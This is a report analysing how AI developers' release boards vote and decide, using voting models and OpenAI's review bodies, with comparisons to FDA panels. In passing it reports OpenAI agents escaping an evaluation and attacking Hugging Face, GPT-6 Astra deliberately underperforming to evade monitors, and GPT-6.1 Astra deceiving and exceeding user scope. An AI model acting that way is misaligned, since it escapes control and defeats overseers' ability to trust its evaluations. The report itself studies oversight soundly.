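| 5 | 0.0374 | 0.0042 |

The first two signals are worthless because even two clear ones give odds of only 5.4, and the board needs odds of 9 to approve a model. A reviewer who expects nobody else to investigate therefore has no reason to investigate either. On a board of any size there is an equilibrium in which nobody investigates and every model is blocked, so the reassuring result about large committees does not hold here. Koriyama and Szentes reply that real evidence varies in strength, and that a single very strong finding can be worth the effort even if nobody else has looked. This is reasonable for safety testing, where one demonstration of serious harm can decide the outcome.

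Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada (2022) are more concerned about large committees. In *Appointed Learning for the Common Good*, they let members choose how accurate their information will be, with greater accuracy taking increasing effort, and allow payments to members. They conclude that a committee must be small to have the best chance of being right. Koriyama and Szentes cite a contrasting result by Martinelli that a very large committee can approach certainty, even though each member does very little, if the first bit of accuracy takes almost no effort.

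Much of the disagreement depends on how much work a reviewer must do to get started. Martinelli's case is a poor guide to release boards because a reviewer has to read several hundred pages before she can form any opinion. *Information Acquisition in Committees* finds that the best committee size can rise or fall as signals become more accurate, so better tests may call for either a larger or a smaller board.

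Extra board members may also be useful even if they add no information. *A Capture Theory of Committees* considers an interested party that can bribe committee members. When members must work for their information, only one becomes informed, but appointing uninformed members is still worthwhile because they make the committee more expensive to capture. On a release board, reviewers who add no evidence could similarly make it harder for executives to push a model through.

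Unanimity looks better when the designer can also pick members for their leanings. In that setting, *Heterogeneity and Unanimity* (Zhao, 2018) finds that the best committee uses a unanimous rule. One member with a moderate leaning casts the decisive vote, and all the others lean strongly the other way and supply information. More polarised committees gather more information under any given rule. But members of such a board would have strong reasons to mislead one another in discussion, so it would suit a developer only if they could check one another's evidence.

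All these models assume that nobody else can see a reviewer's effort, or at least that the voting rule has to encourage it. A developer can address this more directly by assigning each reviewer a different test and requiring her to hand in the raw results before she votes, so that her colleagues can see whether she did the work. This also reduces shared errors, because a reviewer who skips her own tests has to base her vote on something else, and the easiest source is the report that everyone else has read.

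## Who actually decides on releases at AI developers

Under OpenAI's rules, the chief executive or a delegate decides on a release after hearing from an advisory group, and a committee of directors can intervene. The voting models assume instead that the number of reviewers who vote to approve settles the release. OpenAI has published part of its rules, and Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company has produced sworn testimony about how its review bodies worked in practice.

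### The Safety Advisory Group

The Safety Advisory Group reviews every release that falls under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2025) describes it as a "cross-functional body" that evaluates risks and safeguards and makes recommendations to leadership. In the framework, OpenAI sets out the following rules:

- OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the members and the chair.
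- Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them.
- The chair makes any final decisions that the group needs to make.
- Leadership makes the final decision on a release and accepts whatever risk remains.

The framework sets no quorum or required number of votes (k in the voting model), and it does not give the size of the group. If five out of six members thought a model's safeguards were too weak, the chair could still recommend release on the group's behalf. The chair may hold a vote and follow the result, but no published rule requires this.

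OpenAI also specifies that the group cannot "filibuster", because leadership may decide without its participation. A reviewer therefore can't stop a launch by asking for more time or refusing to finish the review, whereas a juror under a unanimity rule can prevent a verdict by holding out.

OpenAI's one-year terms matter because of the career pressures on reviewers. The same leadership appoints the reviewers, decides on releases and runs the business that profits from them. If a reviewer objects too often, leadership can let her term run out instead of dismissing her. OpenAI says the arrangement is meant to bring in fresh perspectives while letting experienced members stay. That is sensible, but a longer, non-renewable term would give reviewers more independence.

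#### What the group may recommend

The group makes two judgements about a model. The first is whether it has crossed a danger threshold, which the group may confirm, rule out or investigate further. The second is whether the safeguards are good enough. Here the group has three options:

1. It can find that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and recommend release.
2. It can ask for further evaluation of the safeguards.
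3. It can find the safeguards insufficient, and recommend stronger ones or different conditions for release.

None of these is a permanent rejection. The second and third options resemble the vote for more tests that made honest rejection easier in Coughlan's model, because a reviewer with doubts can ask for a delay or a restriction instead of trying to stop the product altogether. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That instruction mildly encourages release, but it may also make leadership more willing to accept the group's proposals.

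The group must also consider what other developers have already released. If a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but it must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

In the voting model, this clause lowers the caution level. Reviewers with a caution level of 0.9 consider a dangerous release nine times as bad as a blocked safe one. If half of the harm from a dangerous release would happen anyway because of the rival's model, it would be only 4.5 times as bad, and their caution level would fall to 0.82. The five reviewers in the running example would still want four clear signals. If three-quarters of the harm would happen anyway, their caution level would fall to 0.69 and three clear signals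 would be enough.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether leadership follows the group's advice. OpenAI promises to record the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for releasing the model. It does not promise to publish the recommendation, any dissent within the group, or a notice when leadership has overruled the group.

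### The framework written for regulators

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets its legal obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) said that its first document, the Preparedness Framework, "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and the April 2025 version was still in force when the company released GPT-6 Astra in September.

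Under the newer document, a model may go ahead if the remaining risk is acceptable, and OpenAI writes down a justification that draws on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The document does not name the person or body that gives the approval. For how OpenAI governs releases, it refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework that contains the rules on the chair and the chief executive.

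OpenAI Ireland Limited is the legal provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the European Union, and its board of directors now oversees the risks there. OpenAI does not say whether that board could hold back a European release, or how many directors would have to agree.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by staff of the advocacy organisations Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, calls the document a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. Unlike the new document, the framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. It also commits OpenAI to stop development when a model reaches the "Critical" level until the company has specified suitable safeguards. In the new document, OpenAI says that it "may" seek outside experts' input, while the framework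 commits the company more firmly to outside testing when it judges this necessary and suitable testers are available.

The difference matters because OpenAI faces penalties under California law if it breaks the newer framework. If regulators can enforce only that document, the company could probably bypass its advisory group without breaking any rule that carries a legal penalty. The newer framework refers to the older one's appendix for further detail, which may make this harder, but it is unclear whether a court would treat that reference as a binding commitment.

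In other respects the newer framework is stricter. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, far below the scale of harm that the Preparedness Framework counts as severe. It also adds harmful manipulation and loss of control as risk categories. OpenAI states there that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold, even without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. The criticism that OpenAI watered down its rules is therefore fair for procedure but much weaker for the range of harms it has to consider.

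### The Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024, OpenAI announced a board committee on safety, the Safety and Security Committee. Later that year, OpenAI followed the committee's recommendations and made it an independent body that oversees safety in the development and release of models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's safety committee to oversee security practices as an independent body*. The committee now belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

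OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee gets its strongest powers from agreements that the company made with the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in October 2025. According to Not For Private Gain, the committee can require the company to reduce risks, including by halting a model's release. It also has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. Under the older Preparedness Framework, the committee could review leadership's decisions and the full board could reverse them. A right of approval is stronger than a power of reversal if it applies before release, because directors may be unable to undo the harm once the public is using a model.

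OpenAI has not published the contract or the resolution that sets out the committee's authority, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which actions need its approval. No quorum or voting rule is public either, so a release might need a majority in favour or might go ahead unless a majority objects.

The two defaults can lead to very different results. Suppose each member of a four-person committee had a 70% chance of judging a model correctly and voted accordingly. If release needed a majority in favour, three members would have to approve, and the committee would release 8.4% of dangerous models and 65% of safe ones. If release went ahead unless a majority objected, two approvals would be enough, and the committee would release 35% of dangerous models and 92% of safe ones.

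#### Two formal delays

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit that it had formally requested a delay twice. He said it had asked many other times for information or more data before its final review, and that this had also delayed a model. He reported no pushback from the company.

Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that any body at OpenAI other than management has changed the timing of a release. His mention of a "final review" also suggests that the committee usually looks at a model before launch. But he didn't say which models were involved, what worried the committee or how long the delays lasted. The absence of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked it to give up much.

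The informal delays may be the more important part of the testimony. A member who asks for more data can delay a launch if the company waits for her answer. She risks little blame because she doesn't have to win a vote against the launch or accuse anyone of building a dangerous product.

#### Independence and information

A committee of directors faces less career pressure than a group of employees, but it still has conflicts of interest. As of early September 2026, Kolter was the only director who sat on the nonprofit's board without also sitting on the company's. The agreements required at least one more such director by late October. Two directors who joined both boards in July run businesses that are significant customers of OpenAI.

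The agreements address part of this problem by requiring the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity when they decide on safety and security issues. They must set aside shareholders' financial interests. A director who obeys this rule should have a higher caution level than one who also counts lost revenue. However, the rule is hard to enforce, because a director who wants to release a profitable model can usually argue that it benefits humanity too.

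The committee also depends on the company for information. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs staff to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant to play down the committee, but his answer does not suggest that the nonprofit has many safety experts of its own.

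The escape of OpenAI's agents and their attack on Hugging Face show how this dependence could matter, since the committee cannot object to a risk that nobody reports to it. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to one of the company's own evaluations but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed the cybersecurity evaluations three days later. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about these problems before the attack became public. OpenAI has since assigned the committee to oversee the investigation. The case involved internal testing rather than a release, but the committee's remit includes development as well as deployment.

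### The joint board with Microsoft

Before it had a Preparedness Framework, OpenAI shared a review body with Microsoft, its main investor and technology partner. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI (2023) said that the joint Deployment Safety Board approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain capability threshold. The board did not consider whether to train a model. It put strong emphasis on attempts to provoke harmful behaviour from models. GPT-4 was the first model it reviewed.

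Like the release board in the voting model, this board had to approve a release before it could go ahead, whereas the Safety Advisory Group only gave advice. But the statement leaves out who sat on the board, how many votes an approval required and what the capability threshold was.

The number of votes required for approval would have mattered a great deal on a board shared by two companies. Suppose each company appointed three members, who relied on the same evidence as each other and voted together. A four-vote threshold would require both companies to agree, while a three-vote threshold would let either approve a model alone. If each company's evidence pointed to the right decision 70% of the time, the board would release 9% of dangerous models and 49% of safe ones with a four-vote threshold. With a three-vote threshold, it would release 51% of dangerous models and 91% of safe ones.

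#### The test in India

In practice, whether a model reached the joint board mattered more than the board's rules. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in *The New Yorker* that Microsoft had quietly tested GPT-4 on users in India in 2022 through its search engine, Bing. Microsoft reportedly did so without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises their findings.

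If this account is right, the requirement for both companies to agree failed with the first model it covered, because one of them ignored it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, the Indian deployment was one of the red flags that led OpenAI's nonprofit board to briefly dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, in 2023. None of this shows that the test harmed anyone or that the review board would have refused it.

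#### A disputed clearance

In the second episode, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. She said this was false (Peters, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, 2026). Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's (Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath*, 2026).

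Murati gave this evidence under oath and had direct knowledge of both conversations, but it is one person's recollection of events several years earlier. Two people's accounts of legal advice can differ because one of them misunderstood it, although Murati testified that she did not believe Altman was telling the truth. Her evidence does not establish that the model ultimately went unreviewed.

Both episodes are about whether an AI model has to go before the board at all, and the voting model assumes that it does. Suppose the five reviewers in the running example require four approvals, so that they release 3.1% of the dangerous models they see. If one dangerous model in ten is released without going before them, the overall rate rises to 12.8%. Requiring all five approvals would lower it only to 10.2%, while sending every model to the board would lower it to 3.1%.

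OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to release, powerful agents that it uses only internally, and major changes in how people can use an existing model. If it is unclear whether a model is covered, the Safety Advisory Group decides. On paper, an executive could therefore no longer settle whether a model is covered by reporting what the lawyers had said. But leadership can still make decisions without the group, and the framework does not bind Microsoft or any other partner.

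### GPT-6 Astra and the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decisions on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 show how little the public learns about who makes them. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later. Neither the announcement nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, mentions the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee.

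The announcement uses the framework's test, that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The Safety Advisory Group has to make that assessment under the framework, so it presumably reviewed the model. Nobody outside the company can tell whether its members agreed, or whether the chair or the chief executive overruled any of them.

A reviewer would have had evidence for and against release. In one set of tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, tried to reach off-limits targets 56% of the time when it ran without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. But Astra was harder to monitor. When testers pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught. This should make a reviewer less confident in the good results, because a model that can hide poor behaviour may have behaved well only for the test. OpenAI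 noted that it mostly saw this evasion when it had told the model to evade monitoring.

The group had no published standard to apply either. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI was to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but had not done so. Not For Private Gain argues that the company was improvising its safeguards when it needed them. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back certain larger runs until it had set stricter requirements. It restarted the largest on 28 August. These were real restrictions, but the people who judged the safeguards sufficient seem to have applied a standard that the company was still writing.

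#### The decision to withhold

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

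Jain explained the decision, but OpenAI has not said who made it. Under the framework, the chief executive or a delegate had the final say, and may have accepted a recommendation from the advisory group. The directors' committee may instead have asked for a delay, or the safety team may have withdrawn the model before the group or the committee considered it.

If staff withdraw the worst models before a formal review, the board sees mostly models that are ready and will approve nearly all of them. Most of NASA's launch reviews ended in a unanimous "go" for the same reason. A long run of approvals is therefore weak evidence that reviewers are too willing to approve, unless we also know how many models never reached them.

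OpenAI's decision to cancel the launch of Astra 6.1 counts against the idea that a company under commercial pressure will always release. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that OpenAI cancelled a day before its annual developer event, and that some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. He considers the suspicion that OpenAI wanted publicity, but notes that investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models. OpenAI also kept the underlying model, which it plans to use for later versions, so it lost time and sales but not most of its investment.

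Jackson nevertheless thinks that no private company should make such decisions alone. He argues that OpenAI's good judgement on one occasion doesn't remove its financial incentives, and that competitors may use the delay to overtake it. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. Officials would not profit from the launch, but they would have their own fear of blame, as the drug advisory panels suggest.

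OpenAI, not the government, decided to slow the release of GPT-6 Astra in August. A White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

### Commitments that leave nothing to vote on

A developer can also limit its own discretion by promising in advance what it will do. Anthropic had committed to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios reports that Anthropic rolled back this commitment in February 2026, in an update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of OpenAI's framework.

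Unlike a high approval threshold, a firm commitment to pause does not require anyone to cast an unpopular vote once the company accepts that the condition has been met. Nor can a reviewer then reason that her colleagues' approvals outweigh her warning. People still have to judge whether the condition has been met, so the pressure may move to that earlier decision. The company can also rewrite the commitment when it becomes burdensome, as Anthropic did. OpenAI made the same kind of commitment when it promised to halt development at the Critical level, and a dispute soon followed over whether the company had kept that promise.

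OpenAI has introduced a narrower version for its own staff. Before anyone inside the company uses a model like Astra, the model must go through what OpenAI calls a "blocking alignment evaluation process". A test that blocks use automatically is harder to argue past than a committee, but it catches only the faults its designers thought of and does not protect against a model that recognises the test.

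### Binding votes, advice and vetoes

The table sorts OpenAI's bodies by the power they have over a release.

| Body | Power over a release | Published voting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment Safety Board, as described in 2023 | Binding approval for OpenAI and Microsoft | None |
| Safety Advisory Group | Advice to a single decider | No vote count; the chair has the final say |
| Chief executive or delegate | Final decision, subject to the directors | One person decides |
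| Safety and Security Committee | Contractual right of approval on safety and security; can halt a release | None |
| OpenAI's board of directors | Can reverse leadership's decision | None in the framework |
| Board of OpenAI Ireland | Oversees risk in the European Union | None |

The Deployment Safety Board and the Safety and Security Committee both received a binding right to approve releases. Microsoft reportedly ignored the board's right, and OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the committee's right. Members of the Safety Advisory Group see most of the evidence, but only the chair can be pivotal in the exact sense. The chair decides only what the group recommends, and the other members can affect a release only by persuading someone.

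The pivotal argument could apply most directly today to the Safety and Security Committee. A director on the committee knows that leadership wants to release the model and that the advisory group has probably supported it. If stopping the release takes several votes, she also has to consider what her fellow directors have seen. She might reasonably let all this outweigh her own doubt. She should be less willing to do so if everyone before her relied on the same test results, or if the advisory group's recommendation came without a record of who disagreed.

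## What an advisory vote tells the person who decides

When a chief executive decides after reading the reviewers' recommendations, as OpenAI's rules provide, the threshold is the number of approvals at which he changes his mind. A reviewer's recommendation affects the decision only if it moves the count across that number, so pivotal reasoning applies to advisory votes as well as binding ones. A written rule that the board recommends release by four votes out of five has little effect if the chief executive sees the individual votes and would go ahead with three.

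Economists have studied this problem for shareholders, expert panels and voters, but not for AI developers. Applying their results to release boards is an inference, as are all the figures below for the five-person board.

### A chief executive who is less cautious than the reviewers

Suppose the five reviewers have a caution level of 0.9 and the chief executive has a level of 0.6, so he releases a model if the odds that it is safe are at least 1.5 to 1. If the reviewers report honestly, three clear signals put the odds at 2.3 to 1 and he releases the model, while two put them at 0.43 to 1 and he blocks it. The reviewers would want four clear signals before a release.

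A reviewer with a clear signal can change the decision-maker's choice only when exactly two of her four colleagues report clear signals. Three of the five signals are then clear, and the odds are 2.3, well below the 9 she requires, so she does better to report a warning. A reviewer with a warning signal also reports a warning.

The chief executive can work out that reviewers sometimes vote to block even when their signals are clear, and he will start to discount their warnings. If reviewers with clear signals approved only half the time, he would release the model on two approvals. If they approved one time in ten, he would release it on one. But his discounting gives them no reason to be more honest. A reviewer whose approval would tip his decision faces odds of 2.4 in the first case and 2.0 in the second, so she still prefers to block.

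No level of honesty is stable. For a reviewer's report to matter, the odds that the model is safe must be below 1.5 when the decider hears a warning from her. Changing a warning to an all-clear signal multiplies the odds by at most 5.4, so they cannot exceed 8.2. The reports end up giving him no information, and he acts on the prior. With an even prior, he blocks every model. If everyone had started out 70% sure that the model was safe, he would release every model, however many warnings the reviewers had seen.

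A binding three-vote rule avoids this collapse because the threshold stays at three no matter how the reviewers vote. Reviewers can then settle on approving about 35% of the time when their signals are clear. A chief executive who received the same reports would release with two approvals, and the reviewers would then approve even less often.

Gradwohl and Feddersen's *Persuasion and transparency* proves a general version of this. If a decision-maker can see each committee member's vote, the votes give him no useful information unless his preferences are close to the committee's. Feddersen and Gradwohl's *Decentralized Advice* restates the condition in terms of odds. Separate reports cannot persuade him if his required odds differ from the reviewers' by a factor of more than (p/(1 − p))², where p is the reviewers' accuracy. With accuracy of 0.7 the limit is 5.4, and the factor here is 9 ÷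 1.5, or 6, so the reports cannot persuade him. Adding reviewers does not change the limit.

A gap below the limit may still be too wide for honest reporting. On this board, honest reporting is an equilibrium only if the chief executive also wants four clear signals, which means the chief executive's caution level must be between 0.70 and 0.927.

### When advice still gets through

Shareholders often vote on proposals that management is free to ignore. Levit and Malenko (2010), in *Non-binding Voting for Shareholder Proposals*, show that these votes fail to convey shareholders' views when the interests of shareholders and management are not closely aligned, whereas binding votes always convey some information. But they also find that a non-binding vote can sometimes convey more than a binding one, so shareholders might prefer a non-binding vote even if they could choose a binding one.

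Wolinsky (1999), in *Eliciting Information From Multiple Experts*, considers experts whose preferences are similar to one another's but differ significantly from the decision-maker's. If the experts cannot talk to one another and the decision-maker cannot commit in advance, he learns nothing useful. He learns more if they can confer before reporting, and more still if he can limit them to conferring in separate groups.

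The five-person board shows why conferring helps. Suppose the reviewers pool their signals in private and send only one word, "release" or "block", recommending release when at least four signals are clear. The chief executive then estimates the chance of safety at 94.5% after "release" and 33% after "block". With a caution level of 0.6, he follows the advice in both cases. He would have overruled the board if he had known that exactly three signals were clear, but "block" could mean any number from zero to three. Because he does what the reviewers want, they have no reason to mislead him.

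#### Promising to follow a threshold

The chief executive could get the same result by promising to release the model if and only if four reviewers approve. *Verifiability and effective persuasion* (Cabau and Li, 2022) explains why the promise matters. McLennan showed that the best voting habit a group can share is always an equilibrium, but his result assumes a fixed rule for turning votes into outcomes. It fails when the decision-maker can reinterpret the votes, and applies again if he commits to a threshold in advance. The promise is hard to keep because he will want to break it whenever exactly three reviewers approve.

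According to Wolinsky, a decision-maker who can commit to any rule can sometimes get his preferred outcome in all but one state. In the running example, one such rule would release the model on three clear reports, and also 83% of the time when all five reviewers report warnings. A reviewer with a clear signal would then be afraid to hide it, because if her colleagues all had warnings, her false warning could lead to the release of a model that was almost certainly dangerous. This makes honesty an equilibrium, but no responsible developer would use such a rule. Even by the chief executive's own standards, it does worse than promising to follow four votes.

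*Referenda and Partial Commitment in Policy Making* (Heese, 2026) studies a more practical kind of commitment, in which a group can block one extreme option and the decision-maker chooses among the rest. For example, a release board could block an unrestricted public release, while the chief executive chose among a limited trial, a staged release and no release. In Heese's model, purely advisory votes always allow an equilibrium in which voters convey no information, but this small amount of binding power removes that equilibrium. The results are for large groups whose members would agree with the decision-maker if everyone knew the truth, so they may not apply to a board of five reviewers.

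#### Warnings that need evidence

Cabau and Li study experts who advise a more eager decision-maker, such as a political leader who wants to approve a vaccine sooner than medical advisers do. The decision-maker ignores the experts if they can make only unsupported claims. The paper's main result is that full honesty becomes an equilibrium if experts must back any warning with evidence, because an expert without a warning cannot invent one and an expert who has one wants to show it.

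This suits AI testing fairly well, since a reviewer can produce a transcript of a model helping with an attack, but nobody can prove that none exists. However, honesty helps the chief executive more than the reviewers. Once he knows how many signals are clear, he releases the model if three or more are.

The reviewers can respond by holding evidence back. Cabau and Li describe equilibria in which some experts never reveal unfavourable evidence and the decision-maker relies on the others. If one of the five reviewers never shows her warnings, the chief executive considers only the other four. He then requires three clear signals out of four, a stricter standard than three out of five. The table compares the results, assuming an even prior.

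| How the evidence reaches the chief executive | Dangerous models released | Safe models released | Average loss at caution 0.9 | Average loss at caution 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reports without proof | 0% | 0% | 0.050 | 0.200 |
| One joint recommendation, or a promise to follow four votes | 3.1% | 52.8% | 0.037 | 0.104 |
| Separate reports, with proof of warnings | 16.3% | 83.7% | 0.082 | 0.082 |
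| The same, but one reviewer never shows her warnings | 8.4% | 65.2% | 0.055 | 0.095 |

If the public is as cautious as the reviewers, the public is better off when the chief executive receives a single recommendation than when he sees all the evidence. This holds only if he is much less cautious than the board.

Warnings can also become credible if they take some effort or courage to send. *Informal Elections with Dispersed Information* (Ekmekci and Lauermann, 2024) makes this argument about protests, where the burden of taking part can make protesters more credible. In the running example, if everyone else is honest, a false warning is worth 0.053 to a reviewer with a clear signal, and a true one is worth 0.159 to a reviewer who has seen a problem. A personal burden between those figures would deter only the false warnings. However, 0.053 is about 6% of a reviewer's loss from a dangerous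 release, so having to fill in a form would hardly be enough to deter them.

### How often drug regulators follow their panels

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration does not have to follow its panels' votes but usually does. In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) examined 409 meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. By 30 November 2022, the agency's action matched the panel's majority in 262 of 298 cases, or 88%. They cite earlier studies that found the agency departed from its panels in 28% of decisions on new drugs between 1997 and 2006, and in 22% of votes between 2008 and 2015.

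The agency departed from negative votes more often than from positive ones. It approved 142 of 147 new drugs after a positive vote and 20 of 60 after a negative one. Much of the difference comes from approvals long after the vote, when new evidence may have appeared, so it does not necessarily mean that the agency was more eager to approve drugs than its advisers were. The median time to approval was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. One year after the vote, the agency was about equally likely to have departed from either kind of advice. It had approved 8 of the 66 drugs that panels had voted against and had not approved 22 of the 149 they had supported.

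Agreement does not prove that the votes changed the agency's mind. Daval and colleagues note that panels may predict what the agency already plans to do, or that the agency may organise panels to favour the decision it wants. The agency also chooses when to convene a panel. The number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, and the agency seldom reconvened a panel before approving a drug that the panel had voted against. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions*, a later review, interprets this as an attempt to avoid outside scrutiny, though a motive cannot be established from the counts.

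Individual cases show that the FDA does not in effect use a bare majority as its threshold. It never approved volanesorsen, which a panel supported by 12 votes to 8, but it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after a nearly unanimous vote against. When panels tied, it approved four drugs out of five. The best test of whether the agency has its own threshold would be whether it overrules narrow majorities more often than large ones, but Daval and colleagues recorded only which side won each vote, so their data cannot be used for that test.

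The panels' record is encouraging for advisory boards, but the panels work under favourable conditions. They meet in public and discuss trial data that the agency can check, and in the first year neither side seems much more cautious than the other.

### A second body that can delay the release

A chief executive's decision may not be final. At OpenAI, for example, a committee of directors can halt a release. This report's analysis of such a committee is again inferred from the voting model.

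Suppose the reviewers pool their evidence and the chief executive follows their joint recommendation. The reviewers expect the second body to stop three-quarters of dangerous releases and no safe ones. Approving a dangerous model then does only a quarter as much expected harm, so they require odds of 2.25 to 1 that the model is safe, instead of 9 to 1. They recommend release on three clear signals, where they would have required four without the second body. After both checks, 4.1% of dangerous models get through, compared with 3.1% without the second body. The extra check makes dangerous releases slightly more common, although it also raises the share of safe models released from 53% to 84%. If the second body actually stops only a quarter of dangerous releases, 12.2% of dangerous models get through.

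The second body's effect on reviewers' effort is less regular. If all five reviewers pool their evidence and there is no second body, the fifth reviewer's investigation lowers her expected loss by 0.0042. If a second body stops half of dangerous releases, this reduction rises to 0.0057. The board then still requires four clear signals out of five, whereas four reviewers alone would require only three out of four, so her evidence prevents more mistakes. If the second body stops three-quarters of dangerous releases, the reduction falls to 0.0003, and she has little reason to investigate.

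A second body can also make reviewers more honest if it reads their individual reports. Suppose the directors share the reviewers' caution level of 0.9 and can stop any release. The chief executive would go ahead on three clear signals, but the directors would stop the release unless there were four. The effective threshold is then four, the same as the reviewers' own, and honest reporting is an equilibrium. Honest reporting can break down if the directors are much stricter than the reviewers. At a caution level of 0.95, the directors would want five clear signals, and a reviewer with the only warning would hide it.

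This seems to contradict Levit and Malenko, who find that an activist investor improves non-binding votes only if the activist's interests conflict substantially with the shareholders'. One difference is that an activist has to organise a costly campaign to replace directors, while the committee in this example can stop a release without loss to itself. If stopping a release harmed the directors by more than 0.2, about two-ninths of their loss from a dangerous release, they would let a model with three clear signals through. The effective threshold would then fall back to three, and honest voting would break down again.

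Feddersen and Gradwohl show how a second audience with different preferences can help keep advisers honest when each audience makes a separate decision. In their example, experts advise two cities on whether to build a solar plant. One city manager is more hesitant than the experts and the other is more eager. An expert who exaggerates to persuade the hesitant manager risks misleading the eager one, and she does not know which of them her report will sway. Her own evidence makes it more likely that she will sway one than the other, which can be enough to keep her honest.

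A developer might have a product manager with a caution level of 0.6 decide on a small trial while directors with a caution level of 0.97 decide on general release. The product manager needs three clear reports to approve, and the directors need all five. A reviewer with a clear signal would like to hide it from the product manager but show it to the directors. If both see the same reports, she tells the truth as long as general release matters to her between 3.6 and 76 times as much as the trial. This requires the reviewers to report simultaneously. If they report in turn, a reviewer who has already heard a warning knows that the directors won't approve general release, so she can tailor her report to the product manager.

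### Sending reasons and individual opinions

The chief executive can learn from a vote count how many reviewers approve, but not why. OpenAI requires its advisory group to send a rationale with its recommendations, and the group may ask independent experts for opinions on the evidence. No published rule requires the group to pass on each member's opinion.

Reasons are most useful when someone can check them. A reviewer who must attach the test results behind her warning cannot easily invent one, as in Cabau and Li's model. Gradwohl and Feddersen find that showing individual votes helps if members can verifiably reveal their private information. If a reviewer can offer only her expert impression that a safeguard is weak, explaining it at length doesn't make it checkable, and she still has the same incentive to exaggerate.

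Written reasons can also make an eager chief executive more careful. Three approvals and two warnings normally give odds of 2.3, and he would release the model. But if the reasons show that all three approvals rest on the same test, while the two warnings come from separate tests, the approvals count as only one against two warnings. The odds fall to 0.43, and he blocks the release.

Attaching names to opinions also affects how members behave. Gersbach and Hahn's *Information Acquisition and Transparency in Committees* finds that members work harder when others can see what each of them does, which leads to better decisions, though the members are generally worse off. But Swank and colleagues argue that exposure may push disagreements into private pre-meetings.

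A written dissent sent to the directors may also leak to the press. In Fehrler's work on leaks, a project is as likely to go ahead under the threat of a leak as under formal openness. The threat pushes a committee towards recommending rejection whenever its members have shared precise information. Laboratory results confirmed this, even though participants communicated less strategically than the theory predicted. For a release board, this bias would make dangerous releases rarer, but it would also give the chief executive more reason to discount the board's warnings.
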